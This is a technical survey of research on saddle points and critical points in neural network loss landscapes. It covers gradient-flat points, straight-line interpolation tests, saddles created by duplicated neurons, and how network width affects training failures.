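A saddle would explain both stalls, but so would a long, narrow valley. For example, f = (x² + 0.001y²)/2 has a minimum at the origin and no saddle. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 sets x to zero in the first step but reduces y by only 0.1% per step, so it needs almost 700 steps to halve the remaining distance. Saddle-free Newton reaches the minimum in one step. Switching to saddle-free Newton should therefore produce a sudden improvement whether the stall was caused by a saddle or a valley.

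In the autoencoder experiment, a valley is hard to rule out. The earlier record of 0.69 was set by another method that uses curvature, so much of the improvement may have come simply from using curvature rather than from escaping a saddle. The recurrent network experiment gives somewhat better support for a saddle, because the team also tried a damped version of Newton's method there and it helped little. But damping, which adds a constant to every eigenvalue to make them all positive, also shortens the steps along flat directions, so a damped method could be slow in a valley too. Dauphin and colleagues wrote only that SGD was possibly stuck around a saddle point in this case.

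### Gradient-flat points

A more basic problem, which Frye and colleagues identified in 2020, is that many of the points the Newton searches returned may not have been critical points.

Progress in a practical Newton search is usually measured by half the squared length of the gradient, ½‖∇f‖², which is zero at critical points and positive everywhere else. The gradient of this quantity is H∇f, where H is the Hessian. It is zero at critical points, but also wherever H sends a nonzero ∇f to zero. Frye and colleagues call any point with H∇f = 0 gradient-flat. At a gradient-flat point that is not critical, the loss still slopes, but to first order the gradient does not change along its own direction. The search then has no information about where the gradient might be smaller. The Newton step is also zero at these points if it is computed with the pseudoinverse, the standard substitute when a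 matrix has no inverse.

They illustrate the trap with the function

f(x, y) = x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x + 0.9y⁴ + 5y² + 40.

The function has one critical point, a minimum at (−3, 0), where f = 6.25. Along the x-axis its slope is x³ − 6x + 9 and its curvature is 3x² − 6, which is zero at x = √2 ≈ 1.414. The slope there is 3.34, lower than at any point nearby, and f is about 47.7. Gradient descent would continue downhill to the minimum. A Newton search starting at x = 2, where the slope is 5, first moves to x ≈ 1.17, where the slope is 3.6. The next full step would lead to x ≈ 3.04, where the slope is almost 19, so a search that only accepts reductions in the gradient has to shorten the step. It can then settle near √2 and stop making progress. Occasionally a very large step takes a search away from this region to the minimum.

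This example also shows how a search can report a saddle that doesn't exist. The function has no saddles, but its curvature along x is slightly negative at x = 1.41 and slightly positive at x = 1.42. If a search stopped at x = 1.41 and someone recorded that point as critical, it would be counted as a saddle with a high loss and an index of ½.

To find out whether this happens in practice, Frye and colleagues first tested their search method, Newton-MR, on a network whose critical points are given by exact formulas. The network was a linear autoencoder with four hidden units, and the data were 10,000 artificial points. The method worked well. Successful runs ended with a sudden, very fast fall in the gradient, typically to a squared norm below 10⁻³⁰, and the points with a squared norm below 10⁻¹⁰ had the correct relation between loss and index. When they stopped the searches early, at a squared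 norm of 10⁻², the relation was far from correct.

On a nonlinear autoencoder with the same data, no run showed the fast final fall, and the final gradients were many orders of magnitude larger. The team then ran 100 searches on another small nonlinear autoencoder, trained on MNIST images reduced to 4×4 pixels. After 500 iterations, 14% of the runs had reached a likely critical point, 28% had ended in a gradient-flat region, and 58% had done neither. In 89% of runs, the search passed through at least one point where the gradient lay almost entirely in directions that the Hessian sends to zero.

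A small gradient was not enough to distinguish a critical point from a gradient-flat region. One search ended in a gradient-flat region where the squared gradient norm was 0.00002. This was lower than any value the researchers had seen while training the network, but still far above their threshold for a critical point.

The points that were not critical reproduced the rising curve that Dauphin and colleagues had reported, so the curve can appear without any critical points. The likely critical points were saddles that did not follow this curve. They all had the same loss as a network with every weight set to zero, and a low but non-zero index.

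Frye and colleagues could not check the 2014 searches directly because the original report omits the gradient threshold and other details needed to repeat them. They noted that in the autoencoder experiment, the gradient norm was still around 1 when saddle-free Newton stopped, only about ten times smaller than during training. If the Newton searches ended at similar values, the published curve probably shows gradient-flat points. The large peak of eigenvalues at zero fits this explanation, since Newton searches become unreliable when many eigenvalues are close to zero.

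The problem probably gets worse with over-parameterisation, which adds more zero eigenvalues. The team tested an over-parameterised network with 1,160 weights that had to memorise random labels for 50 images. Of 50 searches, 33 ended without reaching a critical point, and 31 met a gradient-flat region. One search found a poor local minimum with a loss of ln 2, the same as guessing between two labels at random. All of these networks were tiny, and the results do not show that large networks have few saddles. But they remove most of the support that the 2014 searches gave to the comparison with random fields.

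### The straight line from start to finish

Goodfellow and colleagues measured the loss along a straight line instead of looking for critical points. They trained a network and computed the training loss at many points (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁ between its initial weights θ₀ and its final weights θ₁, with α running from 0 to 1. They hoped this would give a clearer view of the loss landscape than a plot of loss against time, which cannot show why the loss has stopped falling.

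They examined seven models, all of which performed well on standard tasks. These included fully connected networks with several activation functions, a convolutional image network, a recurrent language network and a deep linear network. In most of them the loss fell smoothly along the whole line, and checking more closely spaced points revealed no bumps. Two models were exceptions. The convolutional network had a wide, low barrier near its starting point, perhaps because its initial weights were too large. For a generative model called the MP-DBM, the loss along the line had a second dip, at a high value.

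The authors concluded that SGD succeeds because these tasks are "relatively easy to optimize". They also thought very large networks were probably easier to fit, which is nearly the opposite of what Dauphin and colleagues predicted.

The straight line is weak evidence about saddles, though, because training doesn't follow it. In the earlier two-variable example, f = (x² − y²)/2, the path comes very close to the saddle and stays there for a long time. On the straight line between the path's two ends, the loss falls at a constant rate from 0.5 to −0.5, and the line stays at least about 0.7 from the saddle.

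Goodfellow and colleagues knew that SGD leaves the straight line, so they studied its actual path in an appendix. For each point on the path, they computed the loss at points between it and the nearest point on the line, and combined the results into a three-dimensional plot. Most of the models' plots looked much like that of the deep linear network, with no obstacle between the path and the line. In one network, trained on both normal and deliberately distorted images, a low but steep ridge kept SGD in a narrow canyon. In the MP-DBM, SGD stayed well away from the second dip and the plateau around it.

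Most of the pictures showed strong negative curvature early in training, and the authors described SGD as leaving a saddle near the origin without apparent difficulty. They therefore accepted that networks can start near a saddle, but denied that this slows training. They attributed slow progress to long, narrow valleys and to the noise in minibatch gradients.

They also suggested why a saddle might not hold SGD back. Over a short time t, gradient flow moves the weights from θ to approximately

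θ − t∇L + ½t²H∇L.

The last term points in the direction where the gradient grows fastest, so it helps training use negative curvature. A Newton search that tries to shrink the gradient moves in the opposite direction, which is another reason not to assume that training visits the points the search finds.

This study has limits, several of which the authors acknowledged. They chose models that were known to train well, so they may have selected problems without serious obstacles. The plots also discard most of the path's shape. The authors showed that even a random walk in a high-dimensional space produces almost the same semicircular curve in such plots. They did not report SGD's distance from the saddle over time or how long it stayed nearby. Their evidence makes a long stall at a saddle unlikely in these models, but a brief close pass could easily have gone unnoticed.

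### Later versions of the straight-line test

Whether the loss changes smoothly along the line depends on the task. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (Frankle, 2020) repeated the test on MNIST and on three larger image networks. Frankle used 100 points per line and measured the loss on test images, because computing it on all the ImageNet training images would have taken too much computation. He also drew lines to the final weights from points later in training, and on the larger networks these lines soon ran into barriers, which are stretches where the loss rises.

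| Network and data | Loss on the line from the initial weights | Barrier on lines drawn from | No barrier after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Falls early, then levels off | None found | – |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | High for most of the line | About step 16 | Step 8,000 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | High for most of the line | About step 16 | Step 2,000 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | High until the very end | About step 256 | Step 50,000 |

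Frankle concluded that MNIST may be easy to optimise, but that one cannot extend this to modern networks. His results do not support the saddle explanation either, because a barrier on the line blocks only the straight route, and SGD found a way round it in every case.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation*, explain the flat stretch without assuming that training was difficult. In a network with r layers and small initial weights, the signal from the weights at position α on the line is roughly α^r times its final size, because each layer contributes a factor of α. The output biases, which are constants added to the score of each class, grow in proportion to α. Halfway along the line, a four-layer network therefore has half of its final biases but only about a sixteenth of its final signal. If one class has a larger bias than the others, the network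 assigns every image to that class and does no better than guessing until α is close to 1. Training without biases shortened or removed this plateau in the error rate.

The flat stretch on the line is also different from a plateau over training time. Wang and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which gradient flow learns the classes one by one, with a long wait before each while the relevant weights are still small. The straight line does not directly measure those waits.

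Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, deliberately produced lines with barriers and found that the networks still trained well. They identified three common causes of barriers: large step sizes, batch normalisation (layers that rescale signals using the statistics of each batch), and optimisers such as Adam that adjust the step size separately for each weight. In one set of image classifiers with batch normalisation, the loss fell all the way along the line in every SGD run with a step size of 0.1 or less, but rose somewhere on the line in 83% of runs with a step size of 1. These figures include only runs that reached a low training loss.

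They also drew lines to the final weights from random starting points not used in training. The loss along these lines had the same general shape as the loss along the line from the real starting point. The test therefore seems to provide much more information about the landscape around a solution than about the path training took to reach it.

Lucas and colleagues prove that in sufficiently wide fully connected networks, the loss very probably falls all along the line from the initial to the final weights. Such networks train in the lazy regime, so the loss is roughly bowl-shaped along this line. In their experiments, networks whose weights had moved further were more likely to have a barrier on the line.

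That last pattern does not hold everywhere. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, trained an 18-layer image network at several fixed step sizes. The loss fell steadily along the line for the largest and smallest step sizes, but not for an intermediate one, which also gave the best accuracy on test images. In fully connected networks, adding units to the layers that had barriers eliminated the barriers, but this did not work in residual networks, where shortcuts carry signals past some layers. The data alone could change the result. A design with two hidden layers had a smooth line on MNIST but a high barrier when the task was to separate points arranged in spirals.

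Vlaar and Frankle measured accuracy on test images rather than training speed, so their results do not directly test whether saddles slow training. The results do show that neither a smooth line nor a barrier reliably indicates how well training went. In one experiment, they restarted training from the top of a barrier, and the network learned faster and ended up more accurate than before.

### Do networks end up at degenerate saddles?

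Sankar and Balasubramanian (2017) took a third view, more radical than the first two. In *Are Saddles Good Enough for Deep Learning?*, they proposed that successful networks converge to saddles and stay there. They called these saddles degenerate because many of their Hessian eigenvalues are zero.

Their main experiment used MNIST and a network with 25 hidden ReLU units, small enough for them to compute all 19,885 eigenvalues. They trained it with several optimisers, including noisy SGD, which adds random noise to the gradient to help it escape saddles. Each run stopped when the error barely changed from one epoch to the next. The table gives the average counts at that point, when the networks classified about 95% to 96% of images correctly.

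| Optimiser | Positive eigenvalues | Negative eigenvalues | Zero eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 15,877 | 2,383 | 1,620 |
| Adam | 15,958 | 2,274 | 1,625 |
| Adagrad | 15,136 | 3,123 | 1,625 |
| Noisy SGD | 15,546 | 2,713 | 1,625 |

Between 11% and 16% of the eigenvalues were negative in every case, and the paper treated this as proof that training had converged to a saddle. Results were similar in smaller experiments with CIFAR-10 and when the depth or initialisation method was changed.

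The counts establish a saddle only if the gradient was zero, and Sankar and Balasubramanian do not report its size. An error that has almost stopped changing is much weaker evidence, because the error can also change slowly on a gentle slope. This is a real concern because they used cross-entropy loss, which Frye and colleagues note can have critical points at infinity when there is no penalty on large weights. In that case, the weights keep growing and the loss is still falling wherever training stops.

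The negative eigenvalues may also be tiny, as they often are at the end of long training runs. The paper gives their number but not their size or the threshold for counting an eigenvalue as zero.

The zeros probably come from 65 pixels that are blank in every image. Each pixel feeds 25 weights, one for each hidden unit, and a weight whose input is always zero cannot affect the loss. Together, the blank pixels would account for exactly 65 × 25 = 1,625 zeros. These flat directions would be present everywhere in the landscape, before training as well as after it, which would also explain why such different optimisers gave almost the same number.

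If that is where the zeros come from, the count is too low. The network's output layer turns ten scores into probabilities, and adding the same amount to all ten scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. This creates another 26 exactly flat directions, one for each hidden unit and one for the biases. Rounding errors may have turned the zero eigenvalues for these directions into tiny positive or negative numbers, and could also have given other eigenvalues close to zero the wrong sign.

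Sankar and Balasubramanian argue that existing proofs about escaping from saddles do not apply to their networks, because the proofs assume saddles without zero eigenvalues. But the result by Lee and colleagues, and its extension by Panageas and Piliouras, require only one negative eigenvalue, however many others are zero. The points in the table would therefore count as strict saddles if they were critical. The theorem still does not fully cover these experiments, because it assumes a smooth loss and full-batch steps. Even so, Sankar and Balasubramanian most likely stopped training while the loss was still falling slowly, at points that were not critical.

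## How duplicated neurons create saddles, and how their number changes with width

The Newton searches left it unclear how many of the reported saddles were real. Some saddles of a wide network can be built without a search, by taking a critical point of a narrower network and replacing a neuron with two copies. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, proved that this produces critical points of the wider network for any data and loss function. Saddles that arise this way are called symmetry-induced saddles. Their number depends on the width, so they allow a more exact comparison of narrow and wide networks than random surfaces do.

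### Splitting one neuron into two

Take a network with one hidden layer and one output, f(x) = Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x), where neuron i has incoming weights wᵢ and output weight aᵢ, and σ is a smooth activation function. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors e = f(x) − y over the training examples. For a neuron with weights w and a, the slopes of the loss are

- with respect to a: V(w) = Σ e·σ(w·x)
- with respect to w: a·U(w), where U(w) = Σ e·σ′(w·x)·x

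At a critical point both slopes are zero, so V(w) = 0 and, if a is not zero, U(w) = 0.

We can replace the neuron with two copies that have the same incoming weights w and output weights βa and (1 − β)a, where β can be any number. Together they contribute βaσ(w·x) + (1 − β)aσ(w·x) = aσ(w·x), as the original neuron did, so the error on every example stays the same. V and U depend on the rest of the network only through these errors, so they stay the same too. The slope with respect to each copy's output weight is V(w), which is zero. The slopes with respect to the incoming weights are βaU(w) and (1 − β)aU(w), which are also zero.

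The wider network therefore has a critical point for every β, and these points form a straight line. For example, an output weight of 3 can be split into 1 and 2, or into 5 and −2.

### Minima or saddles?

All points on the line have the same loss, but some may be local minima and others saddles. To tell them apart, move the copies' incoming weights a small distance apart, to w + (1 − β)δ and w − βδ. Their weighted average is still w, so the first-order changes in the output cancel. To second order, the loss changes by

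½β(1 − β)·δᵀAδ, where A = a Σ e·σ″(w·x)·xxᵀ.

Suppose the narrow network was at a minimum with upward curvature in every direction. Fukumizu and Amari proved that A then settles the question:

- If δᵀAδ is positive for every δ, the points with β between 0 and 1 are local minima and the rest of the line consists of saddles.
- If δᵀAδ is negative for every δ, the points with β below 0 or above 1 are local minima and the rest are saddles.
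- If δᵀAδ is positive for some δ and negative for others, every point on the line is a saddle, except possibly at β = 0 and β = 1, where the second-order term vanishes and higher-order terms decide. Those two points turn out to be saddles as well.

They checked the first case on a network with one input and two hidden neurons. The best single neuron had an output weight of 0.984 and an incoming weight of 0.475, and A was 1.91. After they split this neuron into two equal halves, the loss was higher at all of the million random points they tested nearby. With one input, A is a single number, so part of the line consists of local minima unless A is zero. With two inputs, A often had eigenvalues of both signs.

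In *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Ding, Li and Sun (2026) extend the rule to any number of copies, with output weights λ₁a, λ₂a and so on, where the λs add up to 1. If A is positive definite (the first case above), the point is a local minimum exactly when every λ is positive. If A is negative definite (the second case), it is a local minimum exactly when one λ is positive and the rest are negative. If the λs fit neither pattern and A is not zero, the point is a saddle.

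The values 0.5, 0.7 and −0.2 fit neither pattern. Moving two copies apart, with their weighted average held fixed, changes the loss in proportion to

λ₁λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂) · δᵀAδ.

The first factor is positive for the pair 0.5 and 0.7 but negative for the pair 0.7 and −0.2, so one of the two pairs can lower the loss whether δᵀAδ is positive or negative.

For n copies with non-zero λs there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible sign patterns, since the λs cannot all be negative. When A is positive or negative definite, at most n of these patterns allow a local minimum. With ten copies, that is at most 10 out of 1,023. The patterns are not equally likely in training, because local minima attract nearby paths, but the rule shows how extra neurons can create a downhill direction at what was a minimum. Ding and colleagues also prove that splitting a neuron at a saddle gives only saddles. Splitting a neuron at a minimum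 gives only minima if the neuron's output does not respond to small changes in its incoming weights.

These results are for networks with one output. With several outputs, a is a vector, and Fukumizu and Amari argue that every point on the line is a saddle. The two copies can split a in different proportions for different outputs. This leaves the loss unchanged but generally gives it a non-zero slope with respect to the incoming weights, so some points arbitrarily close to the line have lower loss. The stretches of local minima may therefore matter less for classifiers, which usually have one output per class.

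### ReLU networks

A ReLU is linear on each side of its kink, so σ″ is zero away from the kink, and A is also zero unless a training example falls exactly on it. When A is zero, moving the copies apart does not lower the loss.

Wu, Şimşek and Ged (2025), in *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks*, worked out the consequences for networks with one hidden layer. Because the loss has no gradient at a kink, they call a point stationary if the loss does not start to fall in any direction. If a network with one output is at a local minimum, and turning a neuron's incoming weights slightly has no first-order effect on the loss, then splitting that neuron gives another local minimum for every choice of output weights. Splitting alone creates no saddles here, unlike in most networks with smooth activations.

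The result is different if the neuron sits at a kink where rotating its weights raises the loss at first order. The split point is then a local minimum only if every copy's output weight has the same sign as the original's. If a copy has the opposite sign, rotating its weights lowers the loss at first order, so the point is not stationary.

ReLU networks still have saddles. Wu and colleagues prove that, with one output, a stationary point is not a local minimum exactly when it contains what they call an escape neuron. This neuron has an output weight of zero, but rotating its incoming weights slightly would give the loss a non-zero slope with respect to that output weight. Changing the incoming and output weights together lowers the loss at second order, much as at a strict saddle.

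### Plateaus while hidden neurons stay alike

Saddles with duplicated neurons had already appeared in studies of training. In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (1995), Saad and Solla analysed a "student" network that learns to imitate a fixed "teacher" network, using a new random example at each step. They fixed all output weights at 1 and trained only the incoming weights. For networks with a very large number of inputs, they derived exact equations for the overlaps (dot products) between the student's and teacher's weight vectors.

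In the main example, the student and teacher networks each had three hidden neurons, and the teacher's weight vectors had length 1 and were at right angles to each other. The student's neurons soon became nearly alike, each overlapping equally with all three teacher neurons. In the small-step theory, each student vector approaches the sum of the teacher vectors multiplied by 1/√(K(2K − 1)), where K is the number of hidden neurons. This multiplier is about 0.26 for K = 3. The student then acts like a single neuron with an output weight of 3, and its error is 0.0203, compared with 0.5 for a student whose weights are all zero.

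The error stayed almost constant until small differences between the neurons had grown. Each student neuron then specialised in one teacher neuron, and the error fell towards zero. In the theory, the differences grow exponentially, with a time constant of about 2πK when K is large, so the plateau lasts longer if both networks have more hidden neurons. Because the teacher widens with the student, the task also gets harder, so this comparison does not show what happens when a wider student learns the same task.

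The starting weights also lengthened the plateau in their example. Saad and Solla set the initial overlaps between different neurons to at most 10⁻¹², but note that random vectors have overlaps of about 1/√N for N inputs, or 0.01 for 10,000 inputs. Growing from 10⁻¹² to 0.01 takes about 23 time constants, so ordinary random weights would have produced a much shorter plateau.

Neurons that are identical, including their output weights, have identical gradients, so they stay identical under gradient flow. Şimşek and colleagues prove that neurons that start different never become identical in finite time. Training from a random start therefore reaches such plateaus only through neurons that are nearly identical.

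Fukumizu and Amari described another way duplicated neurons can cause a plateau. Training first pulls the weights towards a stretch of local minima on the line. If each step uses a single example, noise then moves the weights back and forth along this stretch, where the loss is constant. They escape once they reach the part of the line made up of saddles. In a simulation with three hidden neurons, the error stayed on a plateau for about 50,000 passes through the data and then dropped suddenly. But Fukumizu and Amari started the weights close to the local minimum, so the simulation shows that such a plateau can occur, not that an ordinary start would lead to it.

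In *Dynamics of learning in multilayer perceptrons near singularities*, Cousseau, Ozeki and Amari also attribute slow learning to such regions, which attract training paths.

### Counting the saddles and the minima

Şimşek and colleagues counted the ways of expanding a critical point of a network with r neurons into one of a network with m neurons. Each of the m neurons must copy one of the r originals, and every original needs at least one copy. The number of ways to do this is

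G(r, m) = Σ (−1)^(r−i) · C(r, i) · i^m, summed over i from 1 to r,

where C(r, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from r. Each arrangement gives a separate flat set of critical points, called an affine subspace, with m − r dimensions. The line from the two-copy example is the case m − r = 1. The count leaves out linear and ReLU networks, where rescaling the weights creates further families.

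To count the global minima, let r* be the smallest width that can reach zero loss, and suppose that there is only one solution at that width, apart from reordering its neurons. Copying neurons gives G(r*, m) subspaces of global minima in the wider network. The wider network also has other global minima, because all errors are zero at zero loss, so V and U are zero for any incoming weights. A spare neuron can therefore have any incoming weights if its output weight is zero, and so can a group of identical spare neurons if their output weights sum to zero. At a critical point with non-zero loss, adding such neurons would usually create a slope.

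With idle neurons included, the number of subspaces of global minima is

T(r*, m) = G(r*, m) + Σ C(m, u) · G(r*, m − u) · g(u), summed over u from 1 to m − r*.

Here u is the number of idle neurons, and g(u) is the number of ways to group them, given by Σ G(j, u)/j! summed over j from 1 to u.

The smallest interesting case is r* = 2 and m = 3. Call the two neurons of the solution A and B. Three neurons can copy them in six ways: AAB, ABA, BAA, ABB, BAB and BBA. They can also consist of one A, one B and one idle neuron, which gives another six orders. The formula agrees:

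T(2, 3) = G(2, 3) + C(3, 1) · G(2, 2) · g(1) = 6 + 3 · 2 · 1 = 12.

A critical point of the one-neuron network can expand in only one way, with all three neurons as copies of the original neuron, so G(1, 3) = 1.

The 12 subspaces of minima are also connected. Suppose the network has an idle neuron alongside A and B. The idle neuron's incoming weights can change until they match A's, and A's output weight can then be transferred to it gradually. This leaves the original A idle and free to change in turn. The loss stays at zero throughout. Without the third neuron, the solutions AB and BA would be isolated points. Şimşek and colleagues prove that one extra neuron is enough to connect the global minima they count, whatever the value of r*.

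### Why the balance reverses with width

Minima outnumber saddles by 12 to 1 in this example, but the result is different when r* is large and the network has few extra neurons. Şimşek and colleagues call a saddle k-th level if it comes from a network with k neurons fewer than r*. With h extra neurons, so that m = r* + h, the number of k-th level subspaces for each subspace of minima is approximately

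(r*)^k / (2^k · (h + 1)(h + 2)…(h + k))

when r* is large. For r* = 30 and one extra neuron, this gives 30/4 = 7.5 for first-level saddles. The exact formulas give 6.6. The table shows exact ratios, assuming one distinct critical point at each narrower width.

| Width m | Extra neurons | First-level saddles per subspace of minima | Second-level saddles per subspace of minima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 14.5 | 99 |
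| 31 | 1 | 6.6 | 30 |
| 32 | 2 | 4.1 | 13 |

Saddles outnumber solutions here because they have more spare neurons to arrange. At width 31, a solution with 30 neurons has one spare, while a critical point with 29 neurons has two.

In a very wide network, the number of originals matters more than the number of spares. Each of the m neurons can copy one of r* originals at a minimum, but at most r* − 1 at a saddle. There are roughly (r*)^m arrangements in the first case and (r* − 1)^m in the second. Şimşek and colleagues show that, when m is much larger than r*, the ratio of all symmetry-induced critical subspaces to subspaces of minima is at most about

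((r* − 1)/r*)^m.

For r* = 30 and m = 300, the bound is about 0.00004. The true ratio is even lower because the bound ignores the minima with idle neurons. The bound does not apply to mildly over-parameterised networks. At m = 31 it would be 0.35, but first-level saddles alone outnumber the minima by 6.6 to 1.

The bound also assumes that the narrower networks have at most C(r* − 1, k − 1) distinct critical points at width r* − k, not counting reorderings. For r* = 30, this means one critical point at width 29, 29 at width 28 and 406 at width 27. Having only one at width 29 is a strong assumption that the argument does not justify. Allowing more critical points would mainly increase the required width. If there were a thousand times as many at every width, about 200 more neurons would bring the bound back to the same value. The number of critical points in the narrower networks does not depend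 on m, so as long as it is finite, the minima eventually outnumber the saddles as m grows.

Adding hidden layers moves the ratio further from 1. If every hidden layer has the same r* and m, and the saddles have k fewer neurons in every layer, the ratio for the whole network is the one-layer ratio raised to the power of the number of hidden layers. At r* = 30 and m = 31, the ratio for first-level saddles is 6.6 with one hidden layer, about 44 with two and about 290 with three. In a very wide network, where the one-layer ratio is below 1, each added layer makes the ratio smaller.

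### What the counts leave out

Every subspace in both counts has zero volume, so a large number of saddle subspaces need not occupy much of the landscape. For example, with two inputs and one output, the three-neuron network has nine weights, but its subspace of symmetry-induced critical points has two dimensions and its subspaces of minima have one or two. Whether training passes near a saddle depends on how many random starts lead close to it, which neither G nor T measures. Şimşek and colleagues also trained networks of different widths, but the results of such runs cannot be predicted from the counts alone.

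Many of the saddles may also be irrelevant to a given run. Reordering the neurons produces identical copies of the landscape, and the counts include the saddles in every copy. Şimşek and colleagues prove that if each unit has only one weight, gradient flow never changes the order of the units by size, so the path can come close only to saddles that fit this order. This restriction does not carry over to ordinary networks, where units have more weights and can move around one another, but it shows how a large count can overstate the number of saddles a path could come near.

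The counts also treat all critical subspaces alike, although some contain stretches of local minima. Almost no starting point leads to a strict saddle, so a single stretch of minima that attracts nearby paths could stop more runs than many strict saddles. Sato, Tsutsui and Fujiwara (2020) studied stochastic gradient descent in a model based on Fukumizu and Amari's work and found that noise can also create attracting regions where neurons are duplicated, making learning much slower than with noise-free gradient descent.

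Finally, G omits saddles that do not come from copying neurons. Fukumizu and Amari found one such kind in networks with bias terms. They add a neuron whose output weight is zero and whose incoming weights are all zero except its bias, so its activation is the same for every input. The result is always a saddle if the narrower network was at a typical critical point with non-zero loss.

*Uncovering Critical Sets of Deep Neural Networks via Sample-Independent Critical Lifting* (Zhang, Zhang and Luo, 2025) describes further saddles that depend on the training data. Adding an idle neuron with incoming weights w′ to a critical point with non-zero loss gives another critical point only if V(w′) = 0, which almost no choice of w′ satisfies. Any such critical point is a saddle, because a slight change to w′ leaves the loss unchanged but generally makes the loss's slope with respect to the new output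 weight non-zero. With one output, V(w′) = 0 is a single equation, so with two or more inputs its solutions can form continuous families. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any weights of a narrow network with m neurons and d inputs, some data sets produce such saddles once there are more than 2 + (d + 1)m examples. A network with four neurons and two inputs therefore needs at least 15 examples for this result to apply.

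T can also leave out some minima. Şimşek and colleagues prove that it includes all of them only for certain activation functions and unlimited data. Zhang and colleagues cite a result by Cooper that, for typical data, the dimension of the set of global minima is the number of weights minus the number of examples. A network with 341 weights and 100 examples would have a 241-dimensional set of global minima. If the network of width r* has more weights than examples, the assumption of a single solution at that width generally fails, and T then no longer gives the number of ways to reach zero loss.

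## What training runs at different widths show

Şimşek and colleagues directly tested how width affects training. In one experiment, they knew the smallest width that allowed zero loss and checked whether each run reached zero loss. In another, they trained networks on MNIST and recorded the gradient norm during training.

### Students with 5 and 45 neurons

In the first experiment, a teacher network with four sigmoid neurons, which have a smooth, S-shaped activation function, supplied the targets. The inputs were 1,681 points on a square grid, with coordinates from −5 to 5. The team trained student networks from 50 random starts, using the full data set at every step. They used the Adam optimiser, then switched to a second method to bring each student to the nearest local minimum.

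Student networks with 45 neurons always reached a global minimum, but only some of those with 5 neurons did. The same contrast appeared with three hidden layers, where students slightly wider than the teacher typically failed. A tenfold increase in width may be more than the task needs, since in a test with a different smooth activation function, all 50 students of width 10 learned a four-neuron teacher perfectly.

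Şimşek and colleagues relate the failures to the many saddles that symmetry creates in mildly over-parameterised networks. But their plots of individual student networks show a failed run stuck at a local minimum, which may have happened without a saddle being involved. Duplicated neurons could still be the cause, since some of the flat sets they create contain stretches of local minima.

A run delayed by a saddle looks just like a trapped run until it escapes. If the gradient is almost zero, the sign of the smallest Hessian eigenvalue can distinguish the two. An eigenvalue close to zero is inconclusive, because the run may also be in one of the channels that Martinelli and colleagues found.

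### Failure rates as neurons are added

Safran and Shamir (2017) ran this check in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*. They trained a student network with n ReLU neurons to match a teacher network with k. All output weights were fixed at 1, and the teacher's weight vectors had length 1 and were at right angles to each other. The inputs were Gaussian, and an exact formula gave the average loss over that distribution, so the gradients had no sampling noise. For each pair of n and k up to 20, they ran plain gradient descent from 1,000 random starts. The table gives the share of runs that ended at a local minimum with non-zero loss.

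| Teacher neurons k | Student with k neurons | Student with k + 1 | Student with k + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 13 | 73% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0% |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | 0% |

One extra neuron helped a lot with small teachers but less with large ones. With two or more extra neurons, no run failed at any teacher size tested. No failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Larger teachers may also need more than two extra neurons.

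To show that the failed runs had not stopped at saddles, Safran and Shamir used a computer-assisted proof. Suppose that at the end of a run the gradient norm is at most ε, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue is λ, and B limits the third derivatives. At a distance t from the end point, the loss is then higher by at least

½λt² − εt − Bt³/6.

If λ is positive and ε is small enough, this expression is positive everywhere on some small sphere around the end point, so the lowest point inside the sphere must be a local minimum. Every verified run had stopped within 0.000002 of a local minimum. The proof failed for at most 2.4% of the runs at any size.

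The smallest example had six neurons in both the student and teacher networks. Five student neurons each nearly matched a different teacher neuron. The sixth pointed partly away from the remaining teacher neuron, and the other five compensated by leaning slightly towards that teacher neuron. No small change to this arrangement lowers the loss.

An extra neuron can open a way down. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that, for several infinite families of such symmetric minima, adding one or two neurons turns them into saddles. (Splitting a ReLU neuron at a minimum usually gives another minimum when the data set is finite, but with Gaussian inputs some always fall on the kink, so the loss can curve downwards.)

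In these cases the wider network has more saddles but fails less often, so a falling failure rate does not mean that training meets fewer saddles. Some runs that would have been trapped in the narrower network may only be delayed in the wider one, and their final loss would not show the delay.

### Gradient norms on MNIST

Şimşek and colleagues looked for delays of this kind in their MNIST experiment. They trained networks with one hidden layer at four widths on 10,000 images, again with full-data Adam. The networks used softplus activation, a smooth version of ReLU. In the two narrowest networks, the gradient norm fell and then rose again, and the loss went through a plateau that was shorter in the wider of the two. The gradient norm showed no such pronounced dip in the two widest networks, and in the widest it zigzagged.

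The team concluded that narrow networks spend time near a saddle, and that this time gets shorter as the width increases. They suggested that the widest network passes many saddles briefly without getting very close to any. However, they measured the size of the gradient and of the weight updates, not the distance to a saddle.

It is plausible that the narrow networks' training paths pass near saddle points. A path that approaches a saddle and leaves it would produce a loss plateau with a dip in the gradient norm, and full-data gradients rule out minibatch noise as the cause. But a gentle slope that later steepens would produce the same curves.

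The zigzag is weaker evidence, because the gradient norm can also rise and fall in a valley with no saddle nearby. If gradient descent with step size α crosses a valley of curvature h, each step multiplies the displacement from the valley floor by 1 − αh. The displacement changes sign at each step, growing by 10% if αh = 2.1 and shrinking by 10% if αh = 1.9. Small changes in curvature around the threshold αh = 2 can therefore make the gradient norm rise and fall. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that full-batch Adam also tends to train close to a threshold of this kind. Adam's momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, can cause oscillations too.

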